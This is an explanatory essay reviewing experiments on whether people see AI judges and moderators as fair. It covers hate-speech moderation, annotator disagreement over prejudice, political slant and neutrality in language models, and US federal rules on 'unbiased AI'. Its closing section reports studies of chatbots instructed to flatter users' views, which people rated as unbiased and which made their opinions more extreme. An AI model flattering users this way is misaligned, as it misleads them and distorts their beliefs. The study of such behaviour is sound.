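| Feature of the procedure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
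| The decision is interpretable | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In both experiments, human judges scored higher on fairness than AI judges, a difference Chen and colleagues call the "human-AI fairness gap". In the larger experiment, providing a hearing raised the fairness score by about half the gap, and so did providing an interpretable decision. An algorithm that provided both scored about the same as a human who provided neither. They call this "algorithmic offsetting" and see it as a way to make AI judges acceptable.

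An AI judge can offset its disadvantage in this way only when the human procedure is poor. A hearing and a clear decision also raised the human judge's ratings, and the experiments found no reliable difference in how much each kind of judge gained, so a human who offered both was still rated higher. If a platform removes posts without hearing from anyone, it could replace its moderators with an AI that listens and explains its decisions, and people might think the process just as fair. An employer that already interviews both sides could not expect people to see an AI replacement as equally fair.

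The second experiment also suggests that people rated the algorithm lower more because they doubted its accuracy and thoroughness than because they worried that a machine cannot listen or understand. Chen and colleagues estimated that doubts about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, and doubts about whether the judge had considered all the relevant facts for 27%. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and beliefs about whether John had a voice accounted for only 2%. Participants doubted the algorithm's accuracy even though they had read that it could predict risks "to a very high degree of accuracy".

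These percentages count against the idea that people mainly want someone who understands them. They are less certain than the gap itself, because calculating them requires an assumption that the researchers call strong and impossible to verify. The assumption is that, after allowing for things like trust in legal authorities, nothing else influences both a participant's beliefs about the judge and the fairness rating. Bail also depends on predicting whether someone will flee or reoffend, so accuracy is a natural concern, and nobody has to decide what John meant. The doubt about whether the judge had considered all the facts resembles the complaint Newman and colleagues recorded, that algorithms leave out context, and is at least partly a doubt about whether a machine can consider the whole case.

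The sentencing story is a better test of whether people want human judgment on questions of character, because the judge has to weigh John's history and state of mind. The fairness gap was somewhat larger than in the camera story, but the difference could easily have been chance. Only a few hundred people read each story, so the experiment could also have missed a substantial difference.

The kind of proceeding affected fairness ratings more than the kind of judge did. On average, participants rated the human arbitrator in the camera dispute 3.59 and the algorithm that sentenced John to prison 4.42. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, although they did not design the study to test this. A company's internal inquiry into a remark is also private, and the company runs it, so employees may think it unfair whether a person or an AI decides.

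Most proposals for AI judges keep a person involved, and people seem to find this reassuring. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two further experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The fairness gap disappeared among participants who read about a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say, even when the human barely checked the recommendation. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, likewise found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human judges but saw joint human and AI decisions much like human ones.

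This fits the argument that someone should answer for the verdict, but it fits poorly with the argument that someone should understand the case, because participants were satisfied with a person who had hardly looked at it. The 2026 follow-up warns of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. Having a human in charge closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

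### Experiments on removing hate speech

Court cases differ from disputes over prejudiced language. In several experiments comparing human and AI moderators of offensive posts, people showed much less aversion to AI than they did in court cases.

The largest study is by Gonçalves and colleagues, who surveyed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal in April 2020. Each participant saw a social media post that contained either hate speech or swearing. The hate speech was about Mexicans in the US version, Brazilians in the Portuguese version and foreigners in the Dutch version. Participants then saw a notice that a moderator had removed the post. The moderator was either a staff member (John, Joost or Pedro, depending on the country) or an algorithm called ModerHate. The notice either stated only that the post had broken the rules, linked to the platform's guidelines,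 or named the specific reason, such as hate speech.

Participants rated, on seven-point scales, how fair the outcome and the process were, how legitimate and trustworthy the moderator was, and how transparent the process was. Gonçalves and colleagues had expected people to rate the algorithm as less trustworthy, legitimate and transparent than the human, but ratings of trust, legitimacy and both kinds of fairness did not differ significantly. Participants thought removing hate speech was fairer than removing swearing, by 1.24 points in the United States, 1.13 in the Netherlands and 0.80 in Portugal. The researchers had also predicted that people would prefer a human moderator for hate speech, because recognizing it takes more judgment, but participants showed no such preference.

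The algorithm did better than the human on transparency, but only when the notice gave no reason:

| What the notice contained | Transparency of the algorithm | Transparency of the human |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 4.90 | 4.66 |
| Link to the guidelines | 5.00 | 5.02 |
| Specific reason | 5.26 | 5.33 |

Giving a specific reason for the removal made both the human and the algorithmic moderator seem more transparent, especially the human, but it did not make the removal seem fairer. When the algorithm had removed the post, people who received a link to the guidelines, which is common practice, thought the outcome less fair and trusted the moderator less than people who received no explanation. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people expect an algorithm to respond to them personally and are disappointed by a general rules page. Facebook funded the study with an unrestricted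 gift, and the researchers report that the company had no part in it.

In *Content Moderation on Social Media*, Wang and Kim (2023) ran an online experiment with 478 people that included joint moderation by a human and an AI. The posts attacked either Muslims or gay people, and only some removal notices explained the decision. Participants rated how trustworthy the decision was and how willing they were to accept it. Overall, neither rating depended on who had moderated the post. But when the post was about Muslims and the notice gave an explanation, participants found joint decisions more trustworthy than decisions by a human alone, which made them more willing to accept those decisions. Because this effect appeared for only one of the two target groups, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

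In *When AI moderates online content* (2022), Molina and Sundar studied what people think of when they learn that a machine is the judge. They had 676 people use a system that classified posts containing hate speech or suicidal thoughts. Participants were divided among 18 conditions, which differed in whether the moderator was an AI, a human or both, whether the system flagged the post, and how open it was about its workings. In the most open version, participants could see the list of words the AI used to classify posts and could also suggest their own.

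Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content* reports that people trusted the AI as much as the human on average. Participants who thought of machines as accurate and objective trusted the AI more, and those who thought of them as unable to make subjective judgments trusted it less. The first belief is called the machine heuristic, and the second is close to the main claim of people who want a human judge. Participants who added words to the AI's list trusted it as much as they trusted a human editor, which Molina and Sundar attribute to a greater sense of control. Like John's hearing, the word list gave people a way to contribute, although adding a word allows much less than explaining what one meant.

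Ozanne and colleagues at Cornell University used a more realistic setting. According to Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment*, nearly 400 people thought they were testing a new social network for sharing pictures of food. They logged in at least twice a day for two days. The other users were bots run by Truman, a research platform that simulates a social network. One bot harassed another in a comment, and participants saw that a moderator had dealt with it. The harassment was either clear or ambiguous, and the moderator was an AI, other users, or an unidentified source.

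Participants trusted all three about equally when the harassment was clear. When it was ambiguous, they were more likely to question whether the AI's decision could be trusted and whether the system was accountable, meaning that it acted in the best interest of all users. The comments were harassment and not necessarily hate speech, but this is the best evidence in this group for the view that people want a human judge. It suggests that people will let a machine handle obvious cases but doubt it when a comment needs interpretation, even if they have no stake in the dispute.

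### Why the aversion shrinks

Ozanne and colleagues' result suggests one reason why the other moderation experiments found so little aversion. Gonçalves and colleagues deliberately chose a post that people would recognize as hateful and showed an algorithm correctly removing it. They acknowledge that this may have strengthened participants' belief in what AI can do, and that a preference for humans might have appeared if the right answer had been uncertain. Their participants also never saw the algorithm make a mistake, which is what turned participants against an algorithm in Dietvorst and colleagues' study.

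Participants were also bystanders. Nobody had deleted their words or accused them of anything, so they had little reason to want a judge who would treat them as individuals. The human moderator didn't offer that either, since he held no hearing, and participants knew almost nothing about him except that he was called John and worked on the moderation team. In Qin and colleagues' terms, removing a stranger's post is an impersonal task, so there is less to lose by giving it to a machine.

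Aversion to AI may also be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle and colleagues, 2025) analysed two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded to AI 0.21 standard deviations less favourably than to the alternative, but the difference was close to zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in more realistic studies, so some of the aversion may come from the way researchers test for it. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined experiments with over 119,000 people and also found a small, decreasing reluctance to accept AI. But a decline over time cannot explain the contrast between courts and moderation. Gonçalves and colleagues found no gap in fairness in data collected five months before Chen and colleagues' first experiment, while Demir and colleagues reported a gap for AI judges in 2026.

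Some of the apparent agreement may come from opposing preferences that cancel out in the average. In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2022), Molina and Sundar studied which people apply which stereotypes of machines to a moderator. Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence* reports that people who distrust other humans trust AI moderation more. If half of a company's employees prefer an AI judge for that reason and the other half prefer a person, a survey could show no average preference even though either choice would upset half the staff.

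One person can also have mixed views about algorithmic moderation. Unitary's *Human vs. Machine*, a summary of moderation research by a company that sells moderation software, describes a study in which people rated algorithms about as highly overall as human contractors. The overall rating alone doesn't show their reservations. They thought the algorithms were more impartial but less trustworthy, and many of those who rated the algorithm highly did so on conditions, such as being able to appeal to a human.

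### Whether no difference means trust

A study can find no difference even when one exists. Ozanne and colleagues had about 65 people in each condition, too few to detect a small preference reliably. Gonçalves and colleagues' study is more informative because it was much larger. When the notice gave no reason, participants rated the process 0.06 points fairer with the algorithm than with the human, with a standard error of 0.10. This makes a human advantage of about half a point, like the one Chen and colleagues found in court cases, very unlikely in that setting.

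Even a true tie shows only that people trust the AI as much as the human it was compared with, and they may not trust a platform's moderators much. In Gonçalves and colleagues' study, trust averaged a fairly high 5.27 out of 7 across all conditions. But part of this may reflect approval of the decision, since participants who agreed with a post thought it less fair to remove it. Someone who wants an insult to immigrants removed may give any moderator that removes it a good score.

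These ratings do not show whether the trust was justified. Participants saw a single decision and had no information about how often the moderator was wrong, so they could not have matched their trust to its record. The AI moderators in these experiments also did not question anyone or respond to objections, which current chatbots can do. A system that did so might meet some of the demand for a hearing, or might only appear to. Chen and colleagues warn of hearings that never change the outcome and of explanations that placate people but are untrue.

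## The view that no judge of prejudice is neutral

Other critics deny that a good enough judge could detect prejudice, which the cases for AI and human judges both assume. Calling a remark prejudiced means saying that it breaks a moral standard, and people disagree about the standard even when they agree about who said what and why. Any judge has to apply some standard, so these critics ask whose standard the AI applies.

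Two readers can disagree about the sentence "I don't get government benefits just for being white." One sees a stereotype about Black people and welfare, and the other sees a complaint about government policy. Learning more about the writer may not resolve their disagreement, because they may also disagree about whether resentment of this kind counts as prejudice. An AI that labels the sentence has to side with one of them, and it is taking a side even if that reader is right.

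### Who sees racism in a post

The sentence about benefits comes from an experiment in *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), which asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five contained swearing but no prejudice, and five were ordinary posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The researchers didn't define racism because they wanted participants' own views. They compared the ratings with participants' politics and beliefs.

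The table shows how strongly each trait correlated with rating the five anti-Black posts as racist. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Rater's trait | Correlation with racism ratings |
|---|---|
| Believes that hate speech does harm | 0.53 |
| Holds conservative political views | −0.44 |
| Believes that offensive speech should be free | −0.47 |
| Scores high on a scale of racist beliefs | −0.57 |

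Race mattered much less than these beliefs. Black participants found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they thought the posts were. A company whose raters were racially mixed but politically similar could therefore miss most of the disagreement.

The critics' argument could also be made against the scale of racist beliefs, since the researchers had to use their own standard of what counts as racist. The scale measures resentment of racial minorities, but also denial that racial inequality exists, which some conservatives would call a political opinion.

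Conservatives rated the swearing as more offensive than liberals did, so they were not simply more tolerant of offence. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservatives also found posts in African American English more offensive and more racist. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which collected labels for posts about US elections, found that conservatives applied the label "hate speech" more often. People's politics predict how they label posts, but which side is stricter depends on what the posts contain.

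High overall agreement can conceal such differences. Raters of the election posts agreed 91% of the time about whether a post was hate speech, but their average kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was only 0.32 out of a possible 1. Raters can reach 91% largely by agreeing about the many posts that nobody finds hateful.

Asking the people a remark targets doesn't settle the matter either. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings by members of targeted groups with those by outsiders. Outsiders rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than members did, but rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that members of the same targeted group also differ in their attitudes to reclaimed slurs, which some of them use among themselves, and that automated moderation misses these differences.

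Standards differ between countries too. *Hate Personified* (Masud, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used posts that people in the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom, South Africa and Singapore had all labelled, often differently. When the researchers told GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, where a post came from, it agreed more closely with raters in the three Western countries than with those in South Africa and Singapore. Current models may do better, but a model that serves all five countries still has to choose among their standards.

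### What a majority vote hides

Most hate speech datasets combine several people's ratings into one label. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of these datasets, found that 48 used a simple majority vote and that nine threw out the posts on which raters disagreed. More than half of the datasets did not report who the raters were, and only three reported their political leanings. A developer who trains a classifier on such data usually cannot find out whose standard the classifier has learned.

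An invented example shows what the vote removes. Thirty people rate two remarks as prejudiced or not. Twenty belong to group A and ten to group B. The groups could be political camps or ethnic groups.

| | Group A: "prejudiced" | Group B: "prejudiced" | All raters | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remark 1 | 2 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 12 of 30 | Not prejudiced |
| Remark 2 | 8 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 12 of 30 | Not prejudiced |

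Both remarks get the same label from the same number of votes. Remark 2 splits each group in the same proportion, so it is probably just a borderline case. But everyone in group B finds Remark 1 prejudiced, and almost nobody in group A does. A classifier trained on the final column will treat the two remarks alike. Recording the share of raters who objected would not help, because it is 40% for both.

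The label for Remark 1 also depends on whom the company recruits. If *w* is group A's share of the raters, the share who call the remark prejudiced is

0.1*w* + 1.0(1 − *w*) = 1 − 0.9*w*.

This falls below one half when *w* is more than about 0.56. The remark would pass with 20 raters from group A and 10 from group B. With those numbers reversed, 21 of the 30 raters would call it prejudiced and the label would flip, although nobody had changed their mind. Remark 2 would pass in both cases.

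Whether a single label is a mistake depends on what the developer wants from the raters. *Web(er) of Hate* distinguishes prescriptive guidelines, under which raters apply one given definition, from descriptive ones, under which they use their own judgment. A single label makes sense under prescriptive guidelines, because a rater who departs from the definition has made an error. Under descriptive guidelines, it discards the differences the developer set out to collect. But prescriptive guidelines, like written policies, still rely on the judgment of whoever writes them, which people can also dispute.

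Sap and colleagues recommend predicting how particular people or groups would label a post rather than predicting a single majority verdict, and *Beyond Consensus* (2026) surveys methods for doing this. Such a system could report that group B would find Remark 1 prejudiced and group A would not. This shows a disagreement that the majority label leaves out, but an employer deciding whether to discipline the writer must still choose which group's view counts.

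### The charge that AI makes hierarchy look objective

Some critics fear that an AI judge will absorb the views of dominant groups and present them as a seemingly neutral score. Sap and colleagues found some evidence of this in Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of participants who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of participants who scored low (0.17). For posts in African American English, its scores matched white raters' judgments slightly better than Black raters' judgments.

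These differences are small, and the first narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers call this part of their work a pilot study. Its results support the suspicion that the classifier's standard was closer to some people's standards than to others', but they cannot show how much harm resulted.

Anna Sotnikova, a language researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, says in *The myth of neutrality in Generative AI* that people readily question clearly offensive output, but that subtler patterns can influence them unnoticed. A slightly low score for one kind of insult is such a pattern, so the bias could last. Nobody sees it in a single case, and Bonezzi and Ostinelli's finding that people are slower to see bias in an algorithm's decisions suggests that few will look for it.

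Removing the bias also requires a decision about values. Sotnikova points out that developers cannot align a system with values until they have defined them, and that it is much easier to determine what is illegal than what is fair. A classifier that flagged only illegal threats would avoid many disputes, but it would miss the remark about the Nigerians on the late shift.

### The charge that AI enforces progressive norms

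Other critics think the standard comes from the political left. In their view, developers have built in contested ideas about race and gender, and an AI judge will treat people who reject those ideas as bigots. A conservative employee might say that "white pride" should be judged by the same standard as any other celebration of ethnic identity, and would expect the software to flag only "white pride".

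Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested whether the public sees such a lean. They gave 30 political questions to 24 language models and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Republicans and Democrats agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. People saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, participants perceived a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models on 18 of the 30 questions.

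Because the parties agreed, the result is hard to dismiss as Republican suspicion of technology companies. But the study measured perception, and an accurate answer can seem slanted when the facts suit one party better. It also covered political answers, not verdicts on people's speech.

When the researchers then told the models to take a neutral stance, the models gave more ambivalent answers and participants saw less slant in them, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. An ambivalent answer may suit a question about tax policy, but it would be little use to an employee who asks whether a colleague's remark broke the rules.

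Audits of the models themselves also find a political lean. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models with private weights scored markedly higher on cultural progressivism than models anyone can download. But when asked to classify news articles, the models often labelled neutral ones left-leaning. A model's own political answers are therefore an unreliable guide to how it will judge other people's writing.

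The charges of progressive bias and hidden hierarchy can both be correct, because they mostly concern different systems. Sap and colleagues examined a classifier trained on human labels, while Westwood and colleagues examined chatbots. A single product could also both underrate insults to Black people and lecture its users about privilege. Each body of evidence gives some people a reason to doubt that an AI judge applies their standard of prejudice, though neither shows that a particular judge gives biased verdicts.

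### US government rules on neutrality

In July 2025, US President Trump responded to the complaint about progressive bias by signing the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only large language models whose developers follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

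The order cites one model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures of them. It cites another that refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but complied for other races. These complaints are about inaccuracy and uneven application, and people of any politics could share them. But the order also counts as part of DEI the use of concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which many people regard as descriptions of fact. A tool that warned doctors about unconscious bias in how they talk to patients would rely on one of the listed concepts.

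The order might still allow such a tool if it applies its disputed standard openly. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them, and vendors can meet this requirement by disclosing the instructions or specifications they give a model. The order applies only to government purchases, so private employers and social media companies can choose their own standards.

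The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) explains how agencies should carry out the order. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to add the two principles to their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report outputs that violate them. They must ask vendors for basic documents, such as a summary of the model's training and test results. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, including those that use pairs of prompts on political topics. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it.

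The memo does not define an ideological judgment or set a score that a model must reach. A vendor that trains a model to call ethnic stereotypes prejudiced could not tell from the memo whether this counts as one. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

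Agencies have since taken different approaches. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and others had objected to a contract clause drafted by the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government. The final version mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that a model answers factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government keeps the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend their use at any time.

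The Pentagon kept the original language. On October 20, 2026, it issued templates that help its staff write the principles into contracts and enforce them (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Under both approaches, officials decide what counts as ideological. Critics who think no standard is neutral would say the government has replaced one contested standard with another.

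### Approximating neutrality by procedure

In the main reply to these critics, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) accept much of the criticism. They argue that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, but that developers can approximate it. If no answer is neutral, a fair procedure for choosing among answers may be the best substitute.

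Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed one such procedure in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). Under his standard of "maximum equal approval", an answer to a controversial question should win approval from as many people as possible on each side, and from the same percentage of both. Stray rejects the idea that a neutral AI should never change anyone's mind, because a model trained to have no effect on people's opinions would have to hide good arguments and might even lie.

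Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turn this into a formula. For an answer *y*, let *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*) be the approval it gets from the two sides. The first step is to discard any answer that another answer beats with one side without doing worse with the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, *P*. The second step is to choose the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

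*y*\* = arg min |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|, for *y* in *P*.

The first step matters because an answer that both sides hate equally would also have no gap.

To test the idea, the researchers chose 20 divisive US issues and took 200 questions about them from Reddit posts. Five models answered in their usual way. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer with a paragraph for each side. The 7,434 participants stated their position on an issue, read an answer without knowing its origin, and rated it. The table gives average approval across the issues, on a scale from 0 to 1.

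| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, and GPT's balanced answer each had a gap of only 0.01 between the two sides, but both sides preferred GPT's balanced answer. By the researchers' formula, that answer was the best of the eight kinds on 60% of the issues. The usual answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama all pleased liberals more, which fits the slant that Westwood and colleagues' participants saw in earlier models.

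People approved of the balanced answer almost as much as an answer written for their own side, with approval less than 10% lower on average. The gap was larger on some issues, reaching 26% among conservatives on abortion. A few participants rejected balance itself, including one who wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin."

One issue was whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. The best answers scored 0.70 with both sides, which shows that people who disagree about the law can approve of the same explanation of the dispute. Most of the models' usual answers scored higher with the conservative side, which favoured protection. This counts against the idea that models always take the progressive side on hate speech.

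OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic run their own tests of political even-handedness. One method, which the federal memo gives as an example of a bias test, uses pairs of prompts. A tester might ask a model for one essay in favour of diversity programmes and another against them, then compare the essays' quality and check whether the model refused either request. This resembles a swap test, but it varies political positions instead of identities.

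Stray and colleagues criticize the companies for disclosing too little about their testing methods and for not using human raters. They also object that the tests measure only a liberal or conservative slant, when many people hold a mixture of views. Even a perfect result would be weak evidence that a model judges prejudice neutrally, because the model could write equally good essays for and against diversity programmes and still apply a standard of racism that half the country rejects.

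### When one side is the target

Seeking approval from both sides seems reasonable when people disagree about carbon taxes, but it is harder to defend when one side has insulted the other. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, whom Stray and colleagues cite, is one of a long line of critics who argue that treating unequal parties equally preserves the inequality. By this argument, a judge should be able to call the stereotype about the Nigerian employee prejudiced without the approval of people who stereotype Nigerians.

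Stray and colleagues answer that equal approval usually helps minorities, because a small side counts as much as a large one. They add that people often disagree about which side has more power, and that openly favouring one side would drive the other to other sources of information. They concede that equal approval may not always be right, and they would not give space to incitement to violence.

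Their point about minorities holds only if the minority counts as a side. The researchers suggest a method for choosing sides that guarantees representation to any like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people, where *n* is the population and *k* the number of sides. In a company of 500 people with two sides, a group would need 250 members to be sure of representation. Ten Nigerian employees would be sure of it only if the company recognized at least 50 sides. Their colleagues might well speak up for them, but the method doesn't guarantee that.

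An employer could instead define the sides as people like the target and people who sympathize with the writer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finding of prejudice gets approval of 0.9 from the first side and 0.3 from the second, while a finding of no prejudice gets 0.2 and 0.9. A vague ruling that the wording was "unfortunate" gets 0.6 from both. Maximum equal approval selects the vague ruling, and would do so whether the remark was a clumsy joke or open contempt if the approval figures were the same. A side can also pull the result its way by refusing to approve of any finding against it.

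Stray and colleagues designed their measure for answers to political questions, not for verdicts, which limits how far it extends but is not a flaw in their study. An answer about hate speech law can give each side a paragraph, but a reviewer has to leave a message up or take it down.

Equal approval may work better for choosing the rule than for applying it. Before any dispute, an employer could ask staff with different views, including members of groups that often face prejudice, to rate several draft policies. It could then adopt the one with the most equal support and have the AI apply it to everyone. Stray and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people should choose principles without knowing their own position in society. Employees who don't yet know whether they will be accused or targeted are closer to that condition than two colleagues already in a dispute.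 But they know their ethnicity, and some can guess which role they are more likely to play.

A majority of staff, or even of both sides, could still approve a policy that treats one group badly, and applying that policy evenly would not make it fair. Stray and colleagues note that mediators with close ties to a conflict can sometimes succeed without being neutral, and suggest that an AI that openly declares its viewpoint might also win broad trust. An AI that judges prejudice this way would state and defend its standard rather than claim to have none.

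## Whether AI still seems neutral when it rules against someone

Whatever standard an AI applies, its verdict on a prejudiced remark usually disappoints someone. For the remark about the Nigerians on the late shift, that would be either the writer or the Nigerian colleague. Participants in the experiments on removing hate speech had no such stake, because they were looking at a stranger's post.

People might still believe an AI is impartial after it rules against them, and so accept the loss more easily. Or they might call an AI neutral only when it agrees with them. Recent experiments support both possibilities, partly because they make different comparisons.

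### Losing to an AI or to a manager

*For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments with 2,794 participants that tested whether the outcome of a decision changes how fair people think AI is. Choi and Chao expected people who win to ask few questions about who decided, and people who lose to look for signs of bias in the decision-maker. The machine heuristic should lead those who lose to find less bias in AI than in a person.

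In the first experiment, 177 students at a university in Asia imagined being interns in a dispute with another intern over who deserved the credit for a project and an offer to return to the company. Either a human resources manager with ten years' experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data settled the dispute after reviewing similar incidents, both interns' past behaviour and company policy. Some participants learned that they had won both the credit and the offer, and others that they had won neither. All participants then rated how fair, impartial and free of bias the decision-maker was on a seven-point scale. In the second experiment, 421 US adults, most of them employed, read a similar story about a coworker and a bonus.

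The table shows the differences in perceived fairness. The last row follows from the other figures in the paper.

| Comparison | Interns | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| AI compared with manager, after a win | −0.23 | −0.31 |
| AI compared with manager, after a loss | +0.72 | +0.53 |
| Losing compared with winning, when the manager decided | −1.84 | −2.35 |
| Losing compared with winning, when the AI decided | −0.89 | −1.51 |

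Participants who lost thought the AI was fairer than the manager. Those who won rated the manager slightly fairer, but that difference could easily have been chance. An unfavourable ruling therefore lowered the AI's fairness rating less than the manager's. But participants still thought the AI less fair when it ruled against them than when it ruled for them, and in both experiments this drop was larger than the AI's lead over the manager.

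The next two experiments concerned punishment. Participants imagined that they worked for a transport company and had caused a car accident by speeding on the way to cover a colleague's shift. The AI or the manager then let them off, suspended them for three months or fired them. Choi and Chao gave this story to 248 Americans and then to 638 people elsewhere, mostly in Europe and Africa. Both groups saw an AI that fired them as fairer than a manager who did, and this went with greater acceptance of the decision and more commitment to the company. Choi and Chao found no such benefit after a suspension. An AI judge of workplace remarks might therefore gain little from its reputation when the penalty is only a warning or a deleted message.

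In one experiment that used a real decision instead of a story, 218 students practised clicking on dots as they appeared on a screen, believing that either an AI or a research assistant would assess them. They all then had to do five more practice rounds, however well they had performed. Students thought the AI was fairer than the assistant, and those who saw their assessor as fairer tended to score higher in the final round.

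Choi and Chao used this experiment to ask why the AI seemed fairer. They measured whether students saw the assessor as unemotional and whether they saw it as objective, then estimated how each belief related to fairness and the final score. The path through lack of emotion was statistically significant, but the path through objectivity was not. People may believe a machine has no bad moods or grudges without believing it weighs evidence especially well. However, the students gave all these ratings after the final round, so their scores could have affected how they saw the assessor.

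If an AI seems fair because it lacks emotion, showing sympathy could make it seem less fair. Choi and Chao suggest testing this, since people usually take bad news better from a person who shows empathy. A chatbot that told the writer "I know this is hard to hear" might seem kinder but less impartial.

### Reminding people that AI can be biased

In Choi and Chao's last experiment, all 1,092 participants lost the dispute over the bonus. Some read that a manager had decided, and others that an AI had. A third group was also told that an AI had decided, but read a paragraph explaining that algorithms learn from past decisions and can copy the biases of the managers who made them.

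The researchers conclude that the reminder reduced the AI's advantage. Their coefficients imply that participants rated the ordinary AI about 0.29 points fairer than the manager, and the AI with the reminder about 0.16 points fairer. The reminder seems to have cut the lead by almost half, but ratings of the AI with the reminder did not differ significantly from those of either the manager or the ordinary AI. The experiment is better evidence that the AI's advantage is fragile than that a one-paragraph reminder removes it.

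Even without the reminder, the AI's lead over the manager was smaller than in the first two experiments. In those, the AI had learned from ten years of personnel data, but in this one it worked from the same company manuals as the manager. Some of its earlier advantage may have come from people thinking it knew more about past cases.

The results also depend on what people stand to lose. Choi and Chao discuss earlier research in which successful applicants reacted better to a human's decision than to an algorithm's, while unsuccessful applicants had no such preference. They suggest that applicants hope to gain something new, while the employees in their own stories could lose money or standing they already had. An employee accused of prejudice could also lose what they already have, so the workplace experiments are more relevant than studies of hiring.

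### Chatbots that agree and chatbots that argue

Choi and Chao compared an AI with a person, while Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with one another in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 participants. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how the experiments worked.

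In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the standard model, some with a version instructed to validate their views, and some with a version instructed to question their beliefs and open them to other perspectives. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

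People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They also preferred the sycophantic ones and held more extreme and more certain opinions after talking to them. This is the clearest evidence that people judge an AI's neutrality by whether it agrees with them. No participant talked to a human, so the findings do not show that people would have judged one differently.

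The third experiment, with 1,183 people, compared chatbots that supplied facts with chatbots that only validated or disagreed. Opinions became more extreme and certain mainly because of one-sided facts, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. Seeing the chatbot as unbiased therefore did not protect participants from a biased selection of evidence.

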